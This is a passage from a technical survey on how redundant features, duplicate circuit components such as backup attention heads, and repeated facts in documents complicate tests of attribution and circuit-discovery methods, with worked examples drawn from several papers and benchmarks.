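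Here *n* is the number of probes and *ŷ*ᵢ is 1 if the model chooses the positive class and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, so Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. When the two features are equally predictive, the optimal reliance is 0 and the bias equals the model's reliance. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and σ = 0.6, the optimal reliance on this grid is about −0.67. A model that used both features equally would then have a bias of 0.67, and one that used only the shortcut would have a bias of 1.67, which is outside the range of −1 to 1 given in the paper.

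A positive bias therefore doesn't show that the shortcut is the model's main feature. The paper's example network had a bias of 0.53. At the settings just described, its reliance would be −0.14, so the core feature would still matter slightly more than the shortcut. Raw reliance is more useful for an attribution test because it describes the model without reference to what the model should have done.

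### Depth and nonlinearity

The standard network had eight layers of 128 units with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Hermann and colleagues trained it on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they over-relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The same pattern appeared at σ = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

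Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut's predictivity was fixed at 0.85 and the amplification ratio at 64. Among networks two layers deep, with equal predictivities and a ratio of 32, those with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than purely linear ones. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias.

In the nesting experiment, both features were amplified equally, but the core feature passed through extra layers. The networks favoured the shallower feature, although this result is an average of only three runs.

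### Pixels, birds and faces

Hermann and colleagues varied availability in images by changing the size of a shape. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape encoded one of the latent features. The square carried the core feature and covered 400 pixels, while the circle covered one to five times as many. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, became more biased toward the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the bias remained even when the circle was less predictive.

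A similar pattern appeared in photographs. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The type of bird predicted the label in 99% of the training images, while the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on test images where bird and background disagreed, much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Photographs of faces gave a similar result, with "attractive" as the core label and "smiling" as the other cue.

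The optimal classifier in this comparison identifies both cues without error. A network trained on 1,200 photographs cannot recognise every bird, so for that network the bird is effectively less than 99% predictive, and it is sensible to use the background somewhat more. The gap between the network and the optimal classifier shows that birds are less available, meaning harder to extract, than backgrounds, but it does not show that the network misweights the information it does extract.

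Changing the background directly gives better evidence. Accuracy on the conflicting images rose when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, or when they removed patches of the background or its colour. They then checked the result with four attribution methods. The maps mostly highlighted the background for a network trained on images with small birds, and the bird for a network trained on images with large birds. But the researchers compared the maps by eye on a few images, so the check cannot rank the methods.

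### The neural tangent kernel

Both theoretical accounts of these preferences use the neural tangent kernel. For a network *f* with parameters θ, it is

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

which measures how much a small training step on input *x*′ changes the output for input *x*. In an extremely wide network, the kernel barely changes during training, and one can work out the course of training from its eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs that the kernel multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue λ, without changing the pattern's shape. With squared error, the part of the error along that pattern shrinks as *e*^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate and *t* is time. A network therefore learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

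Hermann and colleagues analyse a wide network with one hidden layer. They rescale each feature slightly and calculate how much the network's predictions change. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any amplification. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ is its mean. Equally predictive features have equal means, so the network favours the more amplified one. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the network should favour the shortcut once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times (1.28/1.04) that of the core feature.

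The theorem gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size, since the first difference between the two sensitivities appears in the ninth derivative. It also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together. If the variance within a class is *s* instead of 1, predictivity becomes Φ(μ/√*s*), which approaches 1 for both features as *s* shrinks. The theorem therefore describes two almost perfect cues better than it describes the noisy ones in the experiments.

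Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to this assumption because real clusters of images are spread out. They analyse a linear network trained on several clusters, where most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Their theorem on learning speed shows that directions toward clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them earlier. Another theorem covers the fully trained network. If the cluster means are at right angles, the coefficient for cluster *k* has the size

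$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k m_k}{V+\pi_k m_k^2},$$

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, *m*_k is the length of its mean and *V* is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 45% of the examples and another with 5%, both with means of length 1. If *V* is 1, their coefficients are 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of more than six. If *V* is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. Assuming tight clusters thus removes most of the effect of having many examples.

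Linear networks can favour a shortcut in Lim and colleagues' account but are unbiased in Hermann and colleagues'. The two results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues vary a feature's scale, while Lim and colleagues vary how many examples support it.

The proofs cover only linear networks, and the evidence beyond them is mixed. Lim and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary networks by redefining availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. In a small ReLU network, the measured availability of a corner patch on digit images rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. They also trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on the face dataset CelebA, and compared the true labels with "shortcut labels". The shortcut labels had higher availability, but in five runs with the usual classification loss the difference was only 0.020 ± 0.016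 for CelebA and 0.015 ± 0.045 for Waterbirds. Lim and colleagues also chose the shortcut labels based on the trained networks' predictions, so some agreement was likely.

The Waterbirds predictions show why one shortcut label is a crude summary:

| Share of images classified as water birds | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 93% | 47% |
| Land birds | 24% | 1% |

On average, changing the bird moves this share by 58 percentage points and changing the background moves it by 34, so the network uses both cues but still relies more on the bird.

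The measure failed outright in another experiment, where the birds were smaller and the network had no pretraining. The network's predictions followed the background more closely than the true label, yet the background label had the lower availability. The network had first learned to call every bird a land bird, because most were, and this kept the measure from detecting its later reliance on the background.

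A more basic limit is that the standard theory holds the kernel fixed. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits. The networks learned colour quickly but later came to depend mainly on the digit. Adding noise to the images increased the bias toward colour, and training on smaller batches reduced it. Their explanation of the batch effect relies on the strong assumption that separate parts of the network already handle each cue, but the observations don't depend on it.

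### Why perfect agreement hides the choice

Suppose two cues, colour and shape, each have two values and always agree in training. At least four rules fit every example: follow the colour, follow the shape, combine them with OR, or combine them with AND. With three classes, six of the nine combinations of colour and shape never occur, and a rule can give any of three answers for each, so 3⁶ = 729 rules fit.

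All these rules give identical outputs on every example in which the cues agree, so they have the same training loss and the same accuracy on any test set of such examples, however large. Measuring performance on this data therefore can't show which rule a model follows. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such a training set underspecified and notes that which cue is correct depends on the task the model will later face. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a training procedure that responds only to performance on such data chooses arbitrarily among the equally good predictors. Although the data don't determine the choice, a model's architecture may still lead it to use colour every time.

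Collecting more data can change the preferred cue if the cues sometimes disagree. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost is the length *L* of the model's description plus *h* bits for each of *N* labels, where *h* is smaller for a more predictive cue. A complex core feature becomes worthwhile when

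$$N>\frac{L_c-L_s}{h_s-h_c}.$$

A two-valued cue that is right 85% of the time leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, and one that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47. If the more accurate cue were the core feature and took 1,000 more bits to describe, the learner would switch to it at about 7,100 examples. If both cues were perfect, neither would leave any uncertainty, so the learner would never switch.

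Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and, in some versions, a watermark that was predictive but hard to learn. As the training set grew, networks moved from using colour to using digit shape in one scenario, and from digit shape to the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, though the real networks shifted gradually. So an answer key that is correct for a network trained on 1,000 examples may be wrong for one trained on 100,000.

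### Building a testbed

These results suggest a procedure for testing attribution methods on duplicate cues. The builder should set predictivity, residual correlation and availability separately, so that any change in reliance has a known source. Here is a small design using the generator above, with the core feature's predictivity always 0.9 (a mean of 1.28):

| Condition | Shortcut predictivity (mean) | Residual correlation | Amplification ratio | Conflicting examples | Optimal reliance |
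|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cues | 0.90 (1.28) | 0.6 | 1 | 12% | 0 |
| More available shortcut | 0.90 (1.28) | 0.6 | 64 | 12% | 0 |
| Less predictive shortcut | 0.85 (1.04) | 0.6 | 1 | 15% | −0.67 |
| Both changes | 0.85 (1.04) | 0.6 | 64 | 15% | −0.67 |
| Both changes, no residual correlation | 0.85 (1.04) | 0 | 64 | 22% | −0.35 |

The first two rows isolate availability, and the last two isolate residual correlation. In the fourth row, a training set of 3,200 would contain about 476 conflicting examples, in which the two features have opposite signs. The core feature would be right in two thirds of these, so the training data contain evidence for relying on it over the other feature. If both predictivities were 0.99 with no residual correlation, only about 63 examples would conflict. The probes need many conflicting examples regardless of how many the training set contains, and the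 900-point grid provides them.

Each condition also needs control models that learn from one cue alone. Marty and colleagues make them by shuffling every other cue across the training examples, so that only one still predicts the label. Without these controls, low reliance on the core feature could mean either that the network could learn the core feature but used the shortcut, or that it could not learn the core feature at all. A control trained on the shortcut alone also tests the reliance measure, which should be close to +1 for that model.

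The builder should repeat every condition with new data and new starting parameters, and report each run as well as the average. If half the networks used only the shortcut and half used only the core feature, the average reliance would be 0, the same as if every network used both equally. An attribution method that gave each feature half the credit would be right about networks that used both equally but wrong about every network that used only one.

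Training-set size, batch size, input noise and pretraining should stay fixed across conditions. In a task where colour was a shortcut for telling cats from dogs, Lim and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch came to depend on colour, while one pretrained on ordinary photographs depended more on the animal.

The builder must then convert attributions into the same terms as the planted features. In the vector data, a feature is a direction spread over 100 input numbers, so no single number is the right answer. For a method based on gradients, the chain rule gives

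$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_s}=\alpha_s\,w_s\cdot\nabla_x f.$$

Leaving out αₛ would understate the shortcut's effect relative to the core feature's by a factor of 64 in the amplified conditions. Even with this correction, reliance is an average over the whole grid, so it can serve as ground truth for attributions averaged over the same probes. A test of individual explanations should instead change each latent feature separately at the input being explained.

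## Transformers with redundant internal pathways

The copies so far have been in the input, but a network can also contain several components that do the same job. In a transformer, the main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, small networks that process each position separately. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. A circuit is a small set of these components and their connections that accounts for one behaviour of the model. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits. An appendix describes a tiny transformer they built on which the search fails.

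### An OR gate made of two attention heads

The transformer has one layer, two attention heads and a residual stream that holds a single number. On the only test prompt, each head outputs 1. The MLP then computes

$$m(x,y)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y),$$

where *x* and *y* are the outputs of the two heads. With both heads working, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the output is 1. With one head removed, it receives 0 and the output is still 1. Only with both removed does it receive 1, which makes the output 0. This is the OR rule of the two-copy example, so each head has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Removing both reveals the dependence, as masking every copy of a fact would in a document. The correct circuit includes both heads, because the MLP reads both.

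Conmy and colleagues tested three methods using zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with 0. Their own method, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards through the connections. It removes one connection at a time, measures how much the output changes, and makes the removal permanent if the change is below a threshold. On the OR gate, removing the first head changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second head then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. ACDC therefore finds only one of the two heads, and the search order determines which.

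The second method, HISP, ranks heads by a score based on gradients. It found neither head, because the ReLU's input is −1 when both heads are working, and its slope there is zero. The third, subnetwork probing, learns which components to keep by balancing performance against the number kept. It found one head and several nodes outside the circuit.

Averaging the gradient over a range of values can fix the second failure, depending on the range. If both heads' outputs rise together from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to each is 1 for the first half of the range and 0 for the rest, so each head gets a score of ½, its Shapley value. If one head's output varies while the other stays at 1, the slope is 0 throughout, so the score is still 0.

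Conmy and colleagues say that this example has easy fixes, but that it is less clear which of them would help with real language models.

### Noising and denoising

One fix is to test components in both directions with activation patching, which copies activations between a run on a clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour, and a run on a corrupted prompt, where it doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by putting its activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient by putting its activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour returns. These are the leave-one-out and add-one tests applied to a model's internal components.

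In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the tiny transformer to three kinds of gate. For AND, the MLP computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1). For what they call an ADDER, the MLP adds the heads' outputs, which they set to 1 and 1.5 to distinguish them. They used zero as the corrupted value.

| Change in the MLP's output | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
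| Noise head 1 in a working run | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2.5 → 1.5 |
| Noise head 2 in a working run | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2.5 → 1 |
| Denoise head 1 in a broken run | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Denoise head 2 in a broken run | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1.5 |

Noising one head at a time reveals both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse. Either method reveals both inputs of an ADDER gate. Most circuit searches use only noising, so they systematically miss redundant components.

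Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions, noising and denoising, and comparing the resulting circuits. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. To get a single combined circuit, they add each connection's two effects and keep the connections with a large total. This takes roughly twice as much work as searching in one direction, but far less than testing every combination of components.

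The idea was tested on the tiny transformer with ACDC, edge attribution patching (a gradient method), and EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep. With noising, all three found both inputs of the AND and ADDER gates. On the OR gate, ACDC and EdgePruning found one input and edge attribution patching found none. Denoising reversed the results for AND and OR.

### Tests on GPT-2 and circuits that are not unique

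Chen and colleagues then applied the three methods to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. One of their tasks was indirect-object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is weak evidence for the label because a connection is labeled OR partly for having little effect when noised alone.

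The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, ordinary ADDER connections appear only in that circuit and are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore aim for circuits of about equal size. But two circuits of exactly equal size have as many connections unique to one as to the other, so the numbers of AND and OR labels would be equal regardless of what the model computes. This makes the labels a poor basis for estimating how common redundancy is.

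The combined search did better on completeness, measured by how badly the model performed after the circuit was deleted. At equal sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections, deleting a combined circuit hurt performance more than deleting a noising circuit. The difference was largest for the gradient method, as expected from the tiny transformer results.

Combined and noising circuits found by ACDC and EdgePruning had about the same faithfulness, which is how well a circuit performs the task by itself. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it difficult to show an advantage over existing circuits, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. Their theory predicts this result because a faithful circuit needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate, so leaving out the other OR inputs doesn't reduce faithfulness.

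This also means the smallest faithful circuit is usually not unique. A model with ten two-input OR gates has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest circuits, all equally good at the task. To look for this variation, Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. Including all the copies makes the result less dependent on chance. For IOI circuits with 5,000 connections, adding denoising reduced the average difference by about 510 connections for EdgePruning, 127 for ACDC and 15 for the gradient method.

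They also compared the gates in GPT-2 with the roles that earlier researchers had assigned to its heads. OR gates nearly always received their inputs from heads with the same role, while AND gates combined heads with different roles. This pattern is expected if the OR gates contain interchangeable copies. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which fits Mueller's point that similar components usually add to one another's effects.

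### InterpBench

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, and a hand-built transformer may be too simple to be a fair test. A program called Tracr can compile a short algorithm into a transformer whose circuit is known exactly, but most of the resulting weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train ordinary-looking transformers to implement a circuit chosen in advance.

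They first assign each part of the circuit to a component of a new transformer. Each round of training then uses two inputs, a base and a source, and has three objectives:

- Run the circuit and the transformer on the base input, but overwrite one part of the circuit and the matching component with their values from the source input. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
- Overwrite a component outside the circuit in the same way, and penalise the transformer if it no longer gives the correct answer for the base input.
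- Run the transformer on the base input without any changes, and penalise wrong answers.

The first objective comes from an existing method, which let components outside the circuit affect the output. The second prevents this, at least when those components are changed one at a time. InterpBench contains 86 models trained this way, 85 on small programs, such as a spam keyword detector, and one on a simplified version of the IOI task.

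Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC did better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons on natural circuits had not found a clear difference between them. Edge attribution patching, which relies on a single gradient, did poorly, possibly because the models' gradients were very small. A version that averages gradients over intermediate values was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

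The answer key has no deliberately planted redundancy, and the training discourages it, though the first 17 models may contain some by accident. Their training overwrote only one outside component at a time, and two components that back each other up, like the two heads of the OR gate, would pass that test. For the 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues instead overwrote each outside component with probability one half, all in the same run, so any given pair is overwritten together a quarter of the time. They say this discourages "backup behavior".

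One of the early models, which repeats tokens in a growing sequence, shows why the change matters. Replacing any single outside component with its average value almost never altered the model's answers, but replacing all of them at once reduced its accuracy to 64%. Hidden redundancy could explain the drop, but so could many small shifts that add up. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the drop could occur because replacing so many components produces activations unlike any the model normally encounters.

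The IOI model's answer key is simpler than the circuit in GPT-2, with three parts and no backups. Each part corresponds to a whole layer of four heads, so the key doesn't indicate whether heads within a layer are redundant. Overwriting a typical circuit component in this model changed the answer 99% of the time, compared with a median of 1.4% for components in the published IOI circuit in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. Good performance on InterpBench therefore shows that a method can find individually necessary components, which is the easiest case for a leave-one-out test.

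### SynthSAEBench

Heads and neurons often take part in many behaviours, so researchers also attribute behaviour to features, which are directions in a model's activation space. They usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few learned units called latents. If a latent mixes two features, even a perfect method for attributing behaviour to latents can't show which feature was responsible.

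*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether SAEs recover features known in advance. It generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 planted features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Each active feature contributes its own direction, multiplied by a random strength. To make features tend to occur together, it draws correlated normal variables and activates each feature whose variable passes a threshold. It also arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, where a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active.

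They gave the SAEs 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they assume that SAEs for real language models are also too small. They then scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that are detected. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify these features, but the SAEs don't separate them as well as the classifiers do.

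When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the random correlations, most SAEs reconstructed the activations better but detected the planted features slightly worse. They explain that an SAE can save space by combining correlated features in one latent. The decline was small, but the correlations were also weak. According to the generator's formulas, most correlations between the underlying normal variables are between −0.1 and 0.1 in the standard benchmark. Even at the strongest setting, most are within about ±0.16, because the generator scales them down to keep the correlation matrix valid. These correlations are much weaker than the 0.9 used in the tests on tables. The trees create much stronger dependence, but a parent and its child are not interchangeable because the parent can occur without the child.

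The benchmark also has no model that uses the features to produce an output, so it tests whether an SAE finds the right units but not whether an attribution method credits them correctly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same synthetic data to check an evaluation that removes latents. The evaluation trains a classifier on examples in which two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male, then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. When the evaluation removed many latents, its scores were negatively correlated with how well the SAEs had recovered the planted features, so successful removal is not good evidence that the latents are the right units.

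### Backup heads in GPT-2

GPT-2's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit contains naturally occurring redundancy. Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. Earlier researchers found eight more heads that take over when these three are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses those eight heads as ground truth.

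The model normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other one. Removing the three primary heads changes this difference by only 0.28. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

A backup that does nothing while the primary heads work has the same leave-one-out effect as an irrelevant head, namely zero. Gong and colleagues prove that in some models the two are also identical in activation and gradient, so no score based on these measurements of the intact model can separate them. Their method instead compares a head's effect before and after the removal of the primary heads. For a candidate head *u* and a set *S* of primary heads, the score is

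$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal E(\delta z_u).$$

Here δ*z*ᵤ is the change in the model's output scores when *u* alone is removed, and δ*z*ᵤ|*S* is the further change when *u* is removed after *S*. ℰ is the average squared size of a change, with more weight on words to which the intact model assigns higher probability.

When the output is a single number and effects are measured by their ordinary squared size, the score under an OR gate is 1 − 0 = 1, because removing copy 2 has no effect while copy 1 is present but an effect of 1 once copy 1 is gone. Under an AND gate, the effect falls from 1 to 0, so the score is −1. An irrelevant component scores 0. Like the Shapley interaction index, the score distinguishes OR from AND, but it needs only four measurements for each candidate, two of which all candidates share.

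Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| How heads are ranked | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
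| Effect after the primary heads are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing three other heads | 0.40 |

The third row includes heads that were important all along, so subtracting the original effect helps. The last row is a control. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth and in how much their removal disrupted the model. Removing those sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much their removal disrupts the model.

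When only 8 of 141 heads are correct, a ranking can have a high AUC and still place many wrong heads near the top. Average precision, which is more sensitive to those mistakes, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best gradient-based score on the intact model. The ranking is a good way to choose candidates, but an analyst would still have to check them.

They also tested whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair. After removing the primary heads, they held the selected heads at their original outputs so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The model's preference for the correct name then fell sharply. Adding the selected heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

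Earlier researchers identified the backup heads in the answer key by removing the primary heads and observing what changed. A score very close to their procedure, the change in how strongly each head directly supports the correct name, reaches an AUC of 0.971. Some of conditional co-ablation's success may therefore come from its similarity to how the key was made. The method also requires the analyst to know the primary heads in advance.

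Real backups are usually imperfect, so the problem is less severe than in the OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on another model in which backups restored about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. The remaining 30% is often large enough for a leave-one-out test to detect the primary component, as Mueller expects, though the test understates its importance.

### Self-repair and the size of the ablation

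Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that appear to compensate for a missing primary component were already responding to it before anyone removed it. Backup heads are usually described as switching on when the primary head fails. An ablation that tests only one replacement value can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response.

Ahmad and colleagues vary the size of the intervention. They ask a model to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false. They identify one or two upstream neurons that carry about half of the signal, then set each neuron to a value between those it takes on the two statements. The dose λ is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway between the two, and −1 at the value from the opposite statement. Replacing a neuron's output with zero or with its average produces a different dose for each prompt.

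They then measure how much a downstream component *r* contributes to the correct verdict. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, they find that the contribution is close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

The constant own_r is the contribution at the halfway point, and γ_r measures how strongly the component responds to the upstream signal. If γ_r is negative, the component pushes the verdict more in the correct direction as the upstream signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight and argue that removing the upstream signal releases an opposition that was already present.

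The experiments covered four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, the intervention could reach ten heads, and seven of them followed the same law, all as counterweights.

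A straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it does not rule out redundancy. The hand-built OR gate also produces one. Suppose head 1 outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, so that a dose of λ sets it to *x* = (1 + λ)/2. The contribution of head 2 is then the output with head 2 working minus the output without it:

$$m(x,1)-m(x,0)=1-x=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\lambda.$$

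This is 0 in the intact model, ½ at the halfway dose and 1 when head 1 takes its corrupted value. Head 2 is a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, with a slope of −½, and it is also a complete backup. Its output stays constant while the MLP's dependence on it changes.

The measured repair therefore depends on the dose. A researcher who used the halfway value would find half as much repair in this gate as one who used the corrupted value. Gong and colleagues computed their scores by setting heads to zero, so the dose may differ between prompts. A benchmark that labels heads as backups should specify the replacement value, and testing several values would show whether the labels depend on it.

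## Documents that state the same fact in several places

In most of the tests so far, an experimenter planted the copies. Ordinary documents also contain copies, which people can check by reading. A report may show a number in a chart and repeat it in the text and the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched for such copies in two existing benchmarks and measured how they affect attribution. The answer to one question, about the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections, is 92%. The benchmark's annotators marked a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the same figure also appears in the text of page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A model can therefore still find the answer if someone covers the first chart.

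That question comes from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs averaging 47.5 pages (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024, *MMLONGBENCH-DOC*). *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other benchmark, MMDocRAG, to test which text and image quotes a model selects as evidence. Yuan and colleagues audited 220 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and 200 from MMDocRAG.

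### Fact units and equivalent evidence

The audit divides each answer into fact units, the separate facts needed to derive it. Looking up a company's income requires one fact unit, while calculating a ratio requires two, the numerator and the denominator. An instance of a fact unit is any region of the document that establishes the fact by itself, such as a paragraph, a chart or a group of table cells. Benchmarks usually mark only one or a few instances, and the audit calls the unmarked ones copies.

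A strict copy gives the same value for the same entity, like "fully 92%" for 92%. A loose copy supports the same conclusion with a different precision or scope, like "about a third" for 33%. Regions that establish the fact only in combination don't count as copies. The equivalent evidence set of a fact unit *u* is

$$E(u)=\{\text{annotated instances of }u\}\cup\{\text{strict copies of }u\}.$$

This is the group that a leave-group-out test must remove to find out whether an answer depends on the fact.

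### How common the copies are

The language model Claude did all the annotation. Following a written protocol, it listed the fact units, checked the annotated evidence, and searched for other instances. Two people then independently re-annotated 60 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. Claude had found copies in 30 of these questions, 15 from each benchmark. The reviewers confirmed all 15 for MMLongBench-Doc and 13 for MMDocRAG, where they judged the other two to be loose copies. In each benchmark, both reviewers also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free, so most of its errors were omissions.

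In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5% of 154 usable questions had a strict copy outside the annotated evidence. In MMDocRAG, 28.1% of 196 questions had an unannotated quote that supplied a required fact by itself. Correcting for errors the reviewers found raises these rates to 30–33% and 34–36%, but the correction for missed copies is based on only 15 questions per benchmark. The rate was 43% in a smaller MMLongBench-Doc sample that Yuan and colleagues had used to develop the protocol, and they could not fully explain why it was higher.

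Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one, and least common in tutorial slides, where 1 of 24 did. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, found a similar contrast between text collections. In company filings, 63.2% of facts also appeared in another passage, compared with 49.7% in patents, 25.1% in the US legal code and 1.4% in Wikipedia. An attribution test that uses only Wikipedia articles will therefore include few copies.

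Ignoring copies of the evidence makes search tools look worse than they are. On 46 questions whose evidence also appeared on another page, the text search method BM25 ranked an annotated page first 19.6% of the time, but ranked a page with sufficient evidence first 43.5% of the time. Crediting equivalent evidence also changes how models rank by their citations. When Yuan and colleagues did this in MMDocRAG, 11% of the pairwise orderings among 65 competitive systems reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, while a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model rose from 20th to 4th. The original score had favoured systems that cited every copy over those that cited one sufficient source.

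These scores measure whether a citation supports the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this corroborative attribution and distinguishes it from contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused the model to give the answer. Removing sources tests contributive attribution.

### Masking one instance or all of them

For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues built 154 six-page inputs. In 56 of them, the fact also appeared on a different page from the annotated evidence. The other 98 were controls, in which a text search found the key number or phrase only in the annotated region. Each input contained the annotated page, any page with a copy of the fact, and other pages from the same document.

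Three models read images of the pages, with grey boxes over the masked lines. Qwen3-4B read only the text, with a placeholder for each masked passage. The analysis used only questions that a model had answered correctly with nothing masked.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct answers with a copy | 29 | 26 | 32 | 25 |
| Survive masking of the annotated region | 86.2% | 76.9% | 93.8% | 76.0% |
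| Survive masking of every known instance | 31.0% | 30.8% | 53.1% | 20.0% |
| Dependence missed by the single mask | 55.2% | 46.2% | 40.6% | 56.0% |
| Controls that survive masking of the annotated region | 15.7% | 20.4% | 33.3% | 11.4% |

Missed dependence is the share of answers that stayed correct when the researchers masked the annotated region but became wrong when they masked every known instance of the fact. It ranged from 41% to 56%, and for these answers a leave-one-out test would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the fact. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. Qwen3-4B also kept 76% of its answers when the researchers masked the copies and left the annotated region visible. Neither location was necessary for most of its answers, as in the OR rule.

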